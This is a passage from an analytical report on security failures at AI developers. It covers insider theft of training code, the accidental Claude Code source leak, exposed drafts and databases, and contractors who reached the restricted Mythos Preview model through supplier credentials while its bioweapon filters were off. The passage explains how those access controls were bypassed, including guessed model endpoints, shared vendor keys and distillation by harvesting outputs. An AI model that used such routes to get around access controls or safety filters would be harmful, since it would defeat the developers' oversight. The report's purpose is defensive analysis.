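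California law was already unfavourable to xAI. Some US states let a company argue that a former employee will inevitably use its secrets in a similar new job, a theory called inevitable disclosure. California rejects this theory because it would amount to a ban on working for competitors, which the state does not let employers impose.

Ding had given his own version of the rule in 2022, when Rongshu's chairman asked him to tell the staff about Google's internal library. He wrote that the documents were confidential, but "knowledge is not" once a person has left. However, the federal definition of a trade secret covers all forms of information and does not exempt what someone has memorised. In practice, a company can rarely prove that a former employee drew on a particular memory, but it has a better chance if the employee copied a file.

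Even if the company can show that a file was copied, it may struggle to show that a competitor used it. Beck Reed Riden points to an earlier self-driving car case in which WeRide accused a former executive of taking its code to a new company. WeRide's expert testified that nobody could have independently developed the driving abilities the new company showed ten weeks after the employee's last day. The court accepted this as evidence of copying. This inference is weaker against OpenAI, which had been building language models for years before xAI existed and frequently releases new abilities.

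The firm adds that even AI companies do not understand how their models work, which would make stolen code harder to trace. This seems overstated, because although a model's weights are hard to interpret, the software used to train it is ordinary code. An expert with access to both companies' repositories could compare them. Getting that access is difficult because courts usually want plausible evidence of use before they make the defendant open its files.

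### Which defences would have caught them

Blocking uploads from work laptops to personal accounts would have closed the route in both cases. The rule is inconvenient, particularly at Google, where the personal storage service is a Google product. xAI would also have had to disable wireless sharing to stop the AirDrop transfer it alleges against Fraiture. An employee could still photograph a screen, but photographing a whole code base would be slow and tedious.

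In both cases, logs let investigators reconstruct what had happened, but logs can prevent a loss only if somebody reads the right entries in time. xAI's review came too late to stop the alleged upload, but it came eight days before Li was due to start at OpenAI, which probably made a difference. At Google, the useful signal may have been the combination of a badge in California and a laptop in China on the same day. That should be rare enough for a person to check, even at a company with trillions of log entries.

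Exit checks were the most obvious missed opportunity. Google and xAI each asked a departing or suspected employee to sign a statement that he had kept nothing. Such a statement helps in court, and xAI is suing Li partly for breaking his. But it relies on the honesty of the person under suspicion. It would be more useful to search several months of the person's uploads before he leaves. If Fuller had done this in December 2023, he would have had a good chance of finding the rest of Ding's files. xAI had four days to run such a search between Li's resignation and his departure.

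Least privilege means giving people access only to what their jobs require. It stopped Ding from opening some internal documents after he resigned. But he worked on AI chips and the networks between them, so he could legitimately read much of what he stole. Li had access to components across xAI's technology stack, and narrower permissions would presumably have reduced what he could take. xAI may have had too few engineers to divide the work that finely when he joined, but it had 17 months to narrow his access before the alleged copying.

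OpenAI has required a second person to approve access to its model weights, but this would be impractical for documents that engineers open all day. A company could instead require approval only for unusual exports, such as moving an entire code repository off its systems. That might have stopped the upload xAI describes, but it would not have stopped Ding from pasting a paragraph into his notes.

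Vetting before hiring would probably have found nothing on Ding, who began talking to a recruiter in China about a year after he joined Google. Later checks on outside employment could have found more, since he held a senior post at one company and founded another. But those checks would have needed a source other than Ding, who lied when Fuller asked.

All these measures are suited to a fairly ordinary thief. A trained spy with a government's help would leave fewer traces, and some developers exclude such insiders from the attackers they aim to stop. A supplier's contractors may also have access without going through the developer's own checks.

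### Monitoring staff and screening by nationality

Close monitoring can harm people who have done nothing wrong. Besides the Google documents, Ding's Notes application contained a summary of a self-help book and advice to himself about getting on with colleagues. Software that reads everything on a work laptop also reads personal notes like these. Researchers may also share less with one another if they expect an investigator to ask why they opened a file, and AI research depends on teams borrowing each other's ideas.

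A company can monitor the points where material leaves it instead of everything employees write. It can reasonably ask about any employee's upload to a personal account. This approach would miss some thefts, including anything a person memorises, but it is easier to explain to staff and would have covered the transfers in both cases.

Lawsuits can also burden innocent staff. OpenAI asked the court to strike passages naming former xAI employees whom xAI did not accuse of taking anything. A company has a legitimate interest in pursuing stolen code, but naming these employees might make other engineers wary of changing jobs.

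Screening by nationality is more contentious. Ding and Li are both Chinese nationals, and xAI states Li's nationality near the top of its complaint, although none of its legal claims depends on it. The US government's China Initiative, which began under the first Trump administration, brought a series of mostly failed cases against academics of Chinese origin. In 2021 a judge acquitted Anming Hu, a former University of Tennessee researcher, of fraud. The judge found that Hu had been caught in confusing rules about his work in China and had made no definitive attempt to deceive the government, according to Times Higher Education's *China spying case ends as US judge acquits Anming Hu* (2021). The Biden administration ended the initiative in 2022.

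Ding also alleged bias at his trial, arguing that the verdict should be overturned because prosecutors had improperly excluded jurors of Chinese descent. Eslinger (2026), in *Ex-Google Worker Can't Get AI Secrets Retrial Over Jury Picks*, reported that Chhabria rejected that claim. Prosecutors had told the jury that it was no crime to want to help China succeed, and that Ding's offence was taking technology that did not belong to him.

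Screening by nationality is a very poor way to find the few people who steal, because it puts many honest researchers under suspicion and ignores people of other nationalities. Its defenders could fairly reply that governments sometimes put pressure on citizens abroad, for instance through their relatives, and that a state could do more with stolen secrets than a start-up could. But screening would have suited Li's case especially badly, since the competitor he was about to join was in San Francisco. In Ding's case, his undisclosed jobs, his uploads and the use of his badge while he was in another country were much better evidence than his nationality, and Google could have looked for all of them without considering where anyone was from.

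## Code and documents published by mistake

Employees also expose secrets by accident, as happened at Anthropic twice within a week in the spring of 2026. On 26 March a reporter told the company that anyone could read thousands of unpublished files connected with its website, including a draft announcement of a new model. Five days later Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, its tool for writing software. The tool's annualized revenue was more than $2.5 billion by that February, according to Business Standard's *Claude Code leak* (2026).

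### How Claude Code's source got out

Developers install Claude Code on their own computers. The program sends requests to a Claude model on Anthropic's servers and carries out the commands the model returns, such as opening a file or running a test. Anthropic distributes Claude Code through npm, a public registry that developers use to download and update software.

Anthropic's programmers write Claude Code in about 1,900 files of TypeScript, a programming language. Before each release, a build tool turns these files into a compact version that computers can run but people can hardly read. Faults are then difficult to trace, because error messages refer to places in the compact version. A source map helps programmers trace them by matching each place in the compact version to the original line. It can also contain the full text of the original files, in which case anyone who has the map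 can read them.

Version 2.1.88 of Claude Code, released on 31 March, included a 59.8-megabyte source map. The security company Trend Micro traces this to two defaults. Anthropic's build tool, Bun, produces full source maps unless someone turns them off, and the project's package included every file that wasn't on an exclusion list. Source maps weren't on the list, so the release exposed about 512,000 lines of code.

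NodeSource's *Anthropic Accidentally Leaked Claude Code's Entire Source* partly blames a known bug in Bun, though Anthropic does not appear to have confirmed this. Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026) reported that the map pointed to a zip archive of the code on Anthropic's own cloud storage, which Trend Micro identifies as Cloudflare's R2. The security firm Penligent points out that R2 keeps files private until a customer switches on public access, so if the report is right, someone had probably made a second mistake. But Trend Micro also found the original text inside the map itself, so the archive may only have made the code easier to download.

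Anthropic called the leak "a release packaging issue caused by human error, not a security breach". Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, wrote on X that releasing the tool involved a few manual steps and the team had got one wrong. Roy Paz, a researcher at the security company LayerX, thought that someone had taken a shortcut around the normal safeguards. Anthropic denied this, according to *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code* (Nolan, 2026). The denial is not very reassuring, because if it is true, the normal safeguards failed to stop the release of half a million lines of code.

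Anthropic had also had a warning in February 2025, when an early version of Claude Code exposed its source code in a similar way. The company removed the software and took the public code down. If it then added an automatic check, the check did not catch the next leak.

### What the code gave away

The package exposed the harness, the software around the model that specifies which tools it can use, gives it standing instructions and limits what it may do. It contained no model weights, so nobody could use it to run Claude without Anthropic. The company said it also contained no sensitive customer data or credentials.

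A good harness makes a model much more useful for programming. *The Claude Code leak that spurred 8,100 DMCA takedown notices* (Jenkins, 2026) explains that the harness assembles the context, which is everything the model receives along with the user's request. The model then chooses an action, the harness carries it out and returns the result, and the model uses that to choose what to do next. Outside developers had already worked out parts of this process from the compact version of Claude Code. The leak let them read all of it, including how Claude Code builds the context.

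According to Axios, the code also contained dozens of finished features that Anthropic had not yet switched on. One would let Claude Code keep working in the background while its user was away, and another would let it review a session and apply the lessons later. Cherny said that Anthropic tries many ideas and never releases most of them, and that it was undecided about an always-on assistant named Kairos. A competitor would therefore have learned what Anthropic was considering, which is less useful than a release schedule but still reduces guesswork.

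Some of the discoveries were merely awkward. The code recorded when people swore at the tool, which Cherny described as one way to tell whether users were having a good experience. It also had an "Undercover Mode", which NodeSource describes as a feature for keeping Anthropic's secrets out of public code contributions.

Security specialists worried more about attackers. The security firm Tanium warned that attackers would study how the tool handles files on a user's computer and how its guardrails work. Paz thought details of Anthropic's internal APIs could help a sophisticated group get around the company's safeguards. Both were predicting harm rather than reporting it, since they commented within about a day of the leak.

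### Takedown notices and a rewrite

Chaofan Shou, a security researcher, noticed the source map and posted a link to the code on X. The post received more than 30 million views. Other people put the code on GitHub within hours, and users there made more than 40,000 forks (personal copies of a repository), according to *Inside Claude Code*. Anthropic withdrew the version from npm, but this did not remove the copies already made.

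Anthropic then sent GitHub a takedown notice, and GitHub disabled more than 8,100 repositories. Many had nothing to do with the leak, including many legitimate forks of Anthropic's public Claude Code repository, which developers are free to fork. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that a developer known as Theo lost a fork that contained no leaked code, only his edit to a set of instructions for the tool. The newsletter writer Gergely Orosz called the takedown an abuse of copyright law. Anthropic said the takedown was an accident, according to AI News' *Anthropic took down thousands of GitHub repos* (2026). Within hours it reduced its request to one repository and 96 forks, and GitHub could restore the rest.

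GitHub disables forks only if a notice explicitly includes them, under a policy it announced in *A Better DMCA Process* (2014). Anthropic's notice therefore presumably covered the whole network of forks, as Meta's had over LLaMA. Such notices have become an efficient way to remove many repositories at once. Jenkins cites GitHub figures showing that 2,661 notices affected 47,288 repositories in 2025, or about 18 each. Anthropic's first attempt affected about a sixth as many repositories as all of that year's notices combined.

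The most popular successor to the leaked code was a rewrite that even an accurately targeted takedown notice would have missed. Korean developer Sigrid Jin used Codex, OpenAI's competing coding tool, to rewrite the core of Claude Code overnight in another programming language, Python, and published the result as Claw-Code. It collected about 100,000 bookmarks on GitHub, faster than any repository before it, and was still available when Jenkins wrote at the end of April.

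Because copyright does not cover functional methods, a competitor may write its own software that does the same job. Companies that want to be safe use two teams. One studies the original and describes what it does, and the other writes new code from that description without ever seeing the original. AI tools can produce a rewrite in a night, but it is unclear whether a model that has just read the original counts as the second team. Jenkins thinks Claw-Code is probably a derivative work, which would ordinarily need Anthropic's permission, though no court has tested this.

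Anthropic could also have trouble proving in court that it owns Claude Code's source code. Claude Code reportedly wrote about 90% of that code, which raises the same doubt about human authorship as model weights do. Anthropic could argue that its engineers directed the work closely enough to count as the authors. But if it sued over Claw-Code and lost on this point, the ruling would establish that it does not own most of the text of a product worth billions. That risk is a good reason to leave Claw-Code alone, though it may not be Anthropic's reason.

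Trade-secret law offers a little more protection in theory. The federal statute can apply to someone who knowingly uses a secret that reached them by accident. But the owner must persuade a judge that the information is secret, which would be hard after tens of thousands of people had copied it.

### The draft announcement of Mythos

The exposure of 26 March began with Anthropic's content management system, the software for writing and publishing its web pages. The system came from an outside supplier and made every uploaded file public unless someone marked it private. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model* that people could request files from it without logging in. Alexandre Pauwels, a University of Cambridge security researcher who examined the material for Fortune, counted close to 3,000 files that Anthropic had never published on its news or research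 pages.

Most of the files seemed to be leftover banners, logos and pictures. But one document described a private retreat for the heads of large European companies, and an image's title mentioned an employee's parental leave. Another document was a draft blog post about a model named Claude Mythos, which the draft also called Capybara in places.

*Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing 'step change' in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the draft described Mythos as "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities". The draft warned that models like it would find and exploit software flaws faster than defenders could respond. Anthropic therefore planned to give the model first to organisations that could use it to repair their own code. After Fortune asked about the draft, Anthropic confirmed that it was testing the model with a small group of customers.

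Anthropic lost the choice of when and how to disclose Mythos, though nobody could have copied the model from this draft. The loss mattered more than usual because the draft set out a cautious release of a model that the company considered dangerous. Potential attackers could also learn from the draft that the model existed and that some outside organisations would have access. No public evidence links the draft's exposure to the people who later used Mythos without permission through a supplier.

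A developer who runs the website iter.ca reconstructed the technical cause in *How the Claude Mythos leak happened*. The system, made by Sanity, lets anyone read published content through an API by default, so that a website can fetch it directly. Anthropic's site did not use this feature, but nobody had turned it off. The developer thinks an employee most likely marked the draft as published in the system before there was a web page to show it. The draft dated from 13 March, so strangers may have been able to read it for 13 days.

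Anthropic appears to have deleted the draft after hearing from Fortune, but the developer could still retrieve it because Sanity keeps earlier versions of every document. The developer emailed Anthropic at 10 p.m. on 26 March and got a reply nine minutes later. By the next morning, the company required a login for all access.

Anthropic said that its AI tools did not contribute to the mistake. Claude did help the iter.ca developer find it, by trying the requests at the developer's prompting and retrieving the content of Anthropic's own website. Nolan pointed out that such tools make it easier to search public systems for forgotten files. Companies that rely on nobody guessing a file's address therefore have less time before someone finds it.

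OpenAI seems to have revealed a model early too. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported on 22 April that some Codex users had briefly seen GPT-5.5 and several unfamiliar names in the model menu, and that a few had used GPT-5.5 before the options disappeared. The report relied on users' screenshots, and some people suspected a publicity stunt. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 within two days, so at least that name was real, and the company can't have lost much.

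### Microsoft's link and DeepSeek's database

Anthropic's two mistakes exposed mostly its own material. Exposures of stored data can do more harm to other people. Wiz, a cloud security company whose researchers search the internet for unprotected systems, reported two of the best-documented cases.

In June 2023, researchers at the security company Wiz looked at a GitHub repository where Microsoft's AI researchers offered free image-recognition models. The repository linked to the files on Microsoft's Azure cloud, but the link also opened everything else in the same storage account, as Wiz's *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers* recounts. This included 38 terabytes of private data, with backups of two employees' computers. The backups held passwords, secret keys and more than 30,000 internal messages from 359 employees.

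The link contained an access token. Whoever creates such a token chooses which files it covers, what the holder can do with them and when it expires. This one covered the whole account and let the holder read, change or delete files. Because model files in this format can contain code, an attacker could have replaced the free models with versions that ran malicious code on the computers of people who downloaded them. Neither company reported that anyone had done so.

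The researchers first published the link in July 2020, and it worked for almost three years, until Microsoft cancelled it two days after Wiz's report. The storage account looked private the whole time. Azure did not record the creation of such tokens, so administrators had no list where they could find this one.

Microsoft scans its public repositories for exposed credentials. Microsoft (2023) acknowledged that the scan had found this link, but that the system had wrongly marked it as a false alarm. The company also said that the exposure involved no customer data.

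In January 2025, as the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek was attracting worldwide attention for its R1 model, Wiz's researchers examined DeepSeek's public internet addresses. Within minutes they found a database that required no password. Wiz reported that it held more than a million log entries, including users' chats and API keys in plain text. Anyone could run commands on the database from a web browser and, depending on its settings, might also have been able to read other files on the server. The researchers did not test this because they only listed what was there.

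DeepSeek closed the database promptly after Wiz contacted the company. It could also replace the exposed keys, which would make any stolen copies useless. But it had no similar remedy for the exposed conversations, and if someone else found the database before Wiz did, they may still have copies.

### Why outsiders noticed first

Anthropic's packaging process and its content system both published any file that nobody had excluded, so overlooking a file was enough to release it. Microsoft's storage was private by default, but a single researcher could override that setting by creating a link, without anyone else's approval. It is not publicly known how DeepSeek's database came to be open.

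In the first three cases, preventing a leak depended on one person getting a step right. People make mistakes at a fairly steady rate, so a company that releases software often will eventually make one that causes a leak. Anthropic seems to have accepted this about Claude Code, since Cherny's response was to automate more of the release process.

Outsiders then found the problem: Shou in the Claude Code package, the researchers and reporter in the Mythos case, and Wiz in the other two. These cases may make companies seem worse at catching their own errors than they are, since companies have no reason to announce the ones they fix quietly. But Microsoft's case suggests that detecting an error isn't enough. Its software had found the link, and the exposure continued because no one acted on the warning.

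The motives of the outsider who finds a leak also make a large difference. Wiz told Microsoft and DeepSeek privately and published only after the companies had secured the exposed data. Fortune alerted Anthropic before reporting on the drafts. Shou announced the Claude Code leak publicly, so Anthropic had no chance to withdraw the package before people started copying it.

### Which repairs the companies adopted

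Making files private by default would have prevented the exposure of the Mythos draft, because an employee would have had to choose to publish it. Anthropic did this for its website's content system when it blocked access without a login. The change should have caused almost no disruption, as the website did not use that kind of access. The same principle works for software packages. A team can list the few files that customers need, rather than the files to leave out, and the packaging tool then excludes everything else, including kinds of file that nobody anticipated.

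An automated release check is a program that inspects the finished package and blocks publication if something looks wrong. It could reject any source map, any file that was absent from the previous version, or a sudden increase in size. Such a check would easily have caught the 59.8-megabyte file that should not have been in version 2.1.88. It has to examine the package itself because the build tool can add files after programmers have reviewed their code. Cherny said that Anthropic had already made some improvements to its automation and that more were coming, but he did not describe them. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the company now blocks source maps or has only automated the step that someone missed.

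GitHub scans public code for text that looks like a credential, a practice called secret scanning. After Wiz's report, Microsoft expanded the rule it supplies for this service. The rule already flagged Azure links to especially sensitive files, and it now also flags links that grant too much access or last too long. Microsoft says it has also fixed the fault behind the false alarm. Scanning would not have helped Anthropic, because ordinary source code and a draft blog post contain nothing that resembles a credential.

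Expiry dates on links limit how long a mistake can last, but only if people cannot extend them freely. Microsoft's researchers originally set their link to expire on 5 October 2021, but on 6 October somebody renewed it until 2051. Microsoft now advises customers to set a lifetime of an hour or less, but Wiz found no upper limit for the type of token involved. Another type that Azure offers lasts seven days at most.

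An hour is also too short for a public download page, which has to work whenever a visitor arrives. A better option, which Wiz suggested, is to keep public files in a separate storage account. A careless link to that account would expose only files the company had already decided to release.

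## Unauthorised access to Claude Mythos Preview through suppliers

On 7 April 2026, twelve days after its draft announcement leaked, Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview and said it had no plans to offer the model to the public. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which describes the model's abilities and risks, called it the company's most capable so far. According to a Verge article that TechYes copied, Anthropic said the model could find and exploit flaws "in every major operating system and every major web browser". The company was worried that attackers would use it.

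Anthropic instead gave about 40 companies, including Apple, Microsoft and Google, access to the model through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could find and fix flaws in their own software before attackers had anything comparable. This gated release was more cautious than Meta's release of LLaMA because the partners did not receive the model's files. They sent requests to a model that stayed on servers Anthropic could control, so it could withdraw their access at any time.

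People outside the programme were reportedly using the model that same day.

### What Bloomberg reported

The story became public two weeks later, on 21 April. Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) relied on documents and one person, who asked not to be named for fear of reprisal. SiliconANGLE (2026) adds that screenshots and a live demonstration supported the account. The evidence that the group had access is therefore fairly strong, but the explanation of how it got in and the assurance that it did no harm depend much more on that person's word.

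The group used a private Discord channel to look for information about unreleased AI models. Its bots searched GitHub for clues, according to Gizmodo. One member had credentials through a job at a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models, but the group still had to find Mythos. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, reports that the group guessed the model's online location from knowledge of Anthropic's past practices. Hackers had obtained that knowledge from Mercor, a company that supplies training data to AI developers.

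Software sends requests to a hosted model at an address, and companies often name these addresses according to a pattern. Someone who has seen a few old addresses can try likely names for a new one. Guessing the address shouldn't be enough to get in, because the server can check whether each credential is valid for that model. If Bloomberg's account is right, either Anthropic had no such check or the contractor's credentials passed it. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* criticises the company for restricting access through its suppliers' environments rather than through technical controls.

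Suppliers may also have shared logins among their staff. Hackread's *Discord-Linked Group Accessed Anthropic’s Claude Mythos AI in Vendor Breach* reports that the intruders exploited shared accounts and API keys belonging to suppliers. When several people use one account, the developer can see from its logs what the account did but not who was using it, and can easily miss an extra user.

The group used Mythos for harmless tasks such as building simple websites, according to The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*. Bloomberg's source said the group's members wanted to play with new models and had no interest in causing havoc. Requests for websites may also have attracted less attention than requests to attack a bank. The group may have reached other unreleased Anthropic models, but nobody has confirmed this.

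Tech Brew's *A random Discord group got Anthropic’s Mythos before CISA did* (2026) pointed out that CISA, the US agency that helps defend civilian government networks, still did not have the model.

### What Anthropic disclosed in August

Anthropic told Bloomberg that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". It had found no sign that the activity had spread beyond the supplier or affected its own systems.

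Anthropic gave more detail on 14 August in a 186-page report on the risks of its models. According to the summary in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the company found, after an outside tip in April, that a handful of contractors working for data-labelling vendors had used a flaw to get themselves an API key. Such vendors employ people to write and grade training examples for developers. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the report's security content, adds that the flaw was in a data collection platform.

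The contractors used the key to reach models outside their assigned work. The route was open for several weeks, and it gave access to Mythos Preview for about two of them. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it and closed the route the same day. Nobody took weights, reached customers' data or broke into Anthropic's core networks.

Anthropic counted its ninety-minute response time from when it learned of the problem. The response was fast, but it made up less than half a percent of the two weeks that Mythos was exposed. Anthropic depended on an outsider to notice the exposure, as it had with its website drafts and the source code of Claude Code.

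For those two weeks, the contractors could also use Mythos without the filters that normally block help with biological weapons. The August report disclosed that these filters had been off from May 2025 to April 2026 for all traffic through the platforms where contractors give feedback on Claude. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the filters and the record of what they would have caught.

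Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 search the stored conversations. It flagged 1,197 as high risk, but all except 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from exercises that deliberately tested the model's limits. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse.

The vendors, not Anthropic, had vetted these 50,000 people. Anthropic conceded in its report that before April 2026, someone with dangerous intentions could probably have got a job at one of the vendors. The company had earlier made a non-binding plan for stricter vetting. According to its policy history (Anthropic, 2026), it said in October 2024 that it was developing a system for partners who needed looser safeguards. The system would compensate for the missing safeguards by checking how trustworthy each partner was and whether the work was beneficial. The feedback platforms lacked the safeguards, and the vetting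 was too weak to compensate.

### One incident or two?

Bloomberg and Anthropic probably described the same incident, though the public evidence does not establish this. In both accounts, contractors reached Mythos Preview in April through a supplier's environment. The dates also fit, since two weeks after the 7 April launch is 21 April, the day Bloomberg published. The outside tip could have been a reporter's question.

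The accounts differ considerably. Bloomberg's source described one contractor who already had credentials and a group that guessed an address, while Anthropic described multiple contractors who exploited a flaw to get a key. The Discord member's employer evaluated models, but Anthropic referred to data-labelling vendors.

Some of these differences may come from wording, since grading a model's answers is a form of evaluation and data-labelling contractors do a lot of it. Hackread's report mentions API keys, which brings the press account closer to Anthropic's. The group could have needed both a key and an address, with each account leaving out one of them. But neither The Next Web's summary of the August report nor the security commentary mentions Discord or Mercor.

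If there were two incidents, Anthropic would look worse, because two sets of people would have reached its most restricted model through suppliers in the same month. In that case, the 90-minute containment might not apply to the Discord group, which reportedly still had access when Bloomberg published its story.

### From Mercor back to LiteLLM

Mercor recruits specialists such as doctors and lawyers to produce training data for AI models. Fortune (2026) put the three-year-old company's value at $10 billion and listed Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta among its customers. Claw Times reported that Mercor confirmed a security breach on 31 March, a week before the Mythos launch.

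The breach began with LiteLLM, a free software library that connects applications to AI services. Attackers obtained a maintainer's credentials and used them to publish two malicious versions, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The versions were available for only about 40 minutes, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach* (2026), but Mercor said it was one of thousands of companies affected. Malicious versions can spread quickly because many companies' systems download new versions automatically.

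This is called a supply-chain attack because victims install the malicious code themselves when they update software they trust. The wider campaign planted code that steals credentials, according to Particle.news' *Meta Halts Work With Mercor After Breach Tied to LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack*. The attackers presumably used credentials stolen this way to reach Mercor's data, though Mercor has not publicly explained how they reached it.

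It is also unclear who breached Mercor. The extortion group Lapsus$ said it was selling about 4 terabytes of the company's data, but GRC Report's *Meta Hits Pause on Mercor as Breach Sends a Chill* found that the evidence pointed to another group, TeamPCP. TeamPCP may have broken in and Lapsus$ may have sold the data, though a seller has a reason to exaggerate what it holds.

The best-documented harm was to Mercor's contractors. The breach exposed screenshots of their computers and their biometric data, according to OECD's *Mercor Faces Lawsuits After AI Training Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Worker Information* (2026). Contractors can't replace biometric data as they could a stolen password. The OECD counted at least seven class-action lawsuits by 23 April. One covered more than 40,000 people. Some plaintiffs also accused Mercor of monitoring contractors' computers and sharing the results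 with clients. Mercor said it strongly disputed the "speculative claims", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

It is less certain what the AI developers lost. Fortune cited unconfirmed reports that the breach had exposed some customers' datasets and information about their secret projects. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) suggested that the losses might include training methods. This is plausible, because a supplier must know what a developer wants its model to learn to produce the right examples. A screenshot taken while a contractor was working could show the instructions for the task.

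The three customers responded differently:

- Meta suspended its work with Mercor indefinitely, which left some contractors unable to log hours.
- OpenAI continued its projects while it investigated whether the breach had exposed its training data.
- Anthropic also investigated, but declined to comment publicly.

None of them appears to have confirmed a specific loss.

If Bloomberg's source was right about Mercor, the breach there let strangers guess where Anthropic would put a new model. Anthropic could have prevented this by giving Mythos an unpredictable address. It had a week to do so after Mercor confirmed the breach, although it may not have known by then what the attackers had taken. An unpredictable address would still have been a weak defence if the server accepted credentials from people who should not have had access.

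Anthropic's 2024 security plans included scanning outside software before installing it, but a developer's scanner doesn't protect a supplier's computers. The developer may not know what the supplier keeps there. beSpacific's *Here's the list of websites gig workers used* recounts that when a spreadsheet of websites used in training Claude became public, Anthropic said the data-labelling company Surge AI had created it and that Anthropic hadn't known it existed. Suppliers can also make ordinary technical mistakes. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed one such mistake, a misconfigured test environment that let Claude models reach the internet.

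A developer can reduce risk through its contracts with suppliers, for instance by limiting how long they keep project files. It can also give a supplier's workers access to only the models they need, with a separate, expiring key for each person. Separate keys would be less convenient for a supplier whose workforce changes every week, but they would let the developer see who was using Mythos and cut off only that person.

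### Why the ability leaked without the weights

The contractors' key let them query Mythos but did not give them a copy of its weights, so they could not run the model after Anthropic cancelled the key.

However, cancelling a key does not remove the answers a user has already received. This matters more for a model that finds software flaws than for one that writes essays. An attacker who had asked Mythos for a way into a popular program could keep using the answer until somebody fixed the flaw, so one good answer might be enough even if they soon lost access.

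Users could also keep their conversations for distillation. In the contractors' case, the blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, worried much more about this than about biological weapons. Anthropic's report treats roughly 10,000 conversations as the number needed for a successful distillation attack. Over two weeks, that would be about 700 a day, which is tedious by hand but easy for a program. Nobody has publicly reported that the contractors did this, and Anthropic reviewed the logs of their use.

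Later evidence is mildly reassuring. In its September threat report, which covers December 2025 to August 2026, Anthropic (2026) described cyberattackers who had misused its smaller models, but said it had found no malicious activity on Mythos. But Anthropic could only report what it had detected, and it didn't know about the contractors until someone told it. It also credited Mythos's safeguards for this, although at least some of them were off for the contractors.

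### Why a larger gate is a weaker gate

David Lindner, chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak "was bound to happen". Glasswing had about 40 member companies, but he estimated that thousands of people at those companies probably had access. He argued that each addition made a leak more likely.

A calculation supports him. Suppose each person with access has the same small chance, p, of misusing it or letting someone else in, independently of the others. The chance that one person does neither is 1 − p. For n people, the chance that they all do neither is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one person does either is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

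The table assumes, purely for illustration, that each organisation gives access to 75 people.

| Organisations | People | Chance of misuse if p is 1 in 1,000 | Chance of misuse if p is 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75 | 7% | 0.7% |
| 10 | 750 | 53% | 7% |
| 40 | 3,000 | 95% | 26% |

If a developer gives 40 organisations access, the people using it would have to be extraordinarily reliable for the developer to have a good chance of avoiding any misuse. Even if each person had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of misusing access, the chance of at least one misuse would be above 99% in a workforce of 50,000, like the one on Anthropic's feedback platforms. Glasswing's membership list also understates the number of people involved, because the contractors in both accounts worked for Anthropic's suppliers. A developer that carefully chooses 40 partners may already have given many more people access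 through its suppliers.

The formula assumes that people act independently, so it doesn't account for weaknesses they share. If all 3,000 people worked through one platform, and the only danger were a 1-in-1,000 chance that it had a flaw anyone could exploit, each person's risk would be the same as in the table's third column, but the chance of any misuse would be 0.1% instead of 95%. If the flaw did exist, though, all 3,000 people could exploit it. Shared weaknesses can therefore make a leak less likely than the formula implies, but much larger. The flaw in the data collection platform and the malicious version of LiteLLM were both shared weaknesses of this kind.

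A contractor who finds a way in can also tell friends on Discord, which raises the risk from everyone who hears about it. Intruders look for the easiest way in, so having 39 careful partners gives a developer little protection if one more is careless. The formula also treats a group building websites the same as one attacking hospitals, so it doesn't measure how much harm to expect.

A developer can lower p by vetting people better and monitoring what they do more closely. Anthropic is moving towards keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days, partly to detect stolen accounts and keys. According to the security commentary on the August report, the company had caught several attacks involving compromised accounts or keys only by examining many requests together. Keeping the data disadvantages customers who had chosen Claude on the condition that Anthropic kept none of it.

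Another option is to restrict what the model will do, so that less depends on who is using it. Anthropic later did this with Claude Fable 5, which has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5 but more extensive filters on its answers. Anthropic released Fable 5 generally and kept Mythos 5 for invited users. If a customer's key leaks, the filters still apply unless someone has switched them off, as happened on the feedback platforms.

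### Did limited release still buy time?

Supporters of the limited release can reasonably say that one leak doesn't make it a failure. Its purpose was to let defenders fix flaws before attackers found them, and some defenders did. On the day Bloomberg published its story, Mozilla said it had used Mythos to identify and fix 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox. Anthropic had used the model to find a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. According to The Next Web, Project Glasswing found 10,000 critical flaws in a month. In June, Fadilpašić (2026) reported that testing with Mythos had also uncovered vulnerabilities in secret US government systems and software.

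The unauthorised access is best compared with a general release on 7 April, which would have given the same ability to anyone with an account. By that comparison, a handful of hobbyists making websites is a small loss. The Firefox fixes are the strongest evidence of a benefit, because Mozilla had already made them. The 10,000 flaws are weaker evidence, since finding a flaw protects nobody until the software's maker fixes it and users install the update, and the list of unfixed flaws can also leak in the meantime.

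Lindner was more pessimistic, saying that if a random Discord group could get in, "it's already been breached by China". He offered no evidence, and a state's spies would not necessarily have used the same route. But they would be less likely than hobbyists to show a reporter what they had done, so the lack of a second public case is weak evidence that no one else got in. Lindner was also unsure how much of the model's supposed danger was marketing, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called Anthropic's promotion of it "fear-based marketing". If their suspicions were right, the leak did less harm than people feared, and limiting the release also achieved less.

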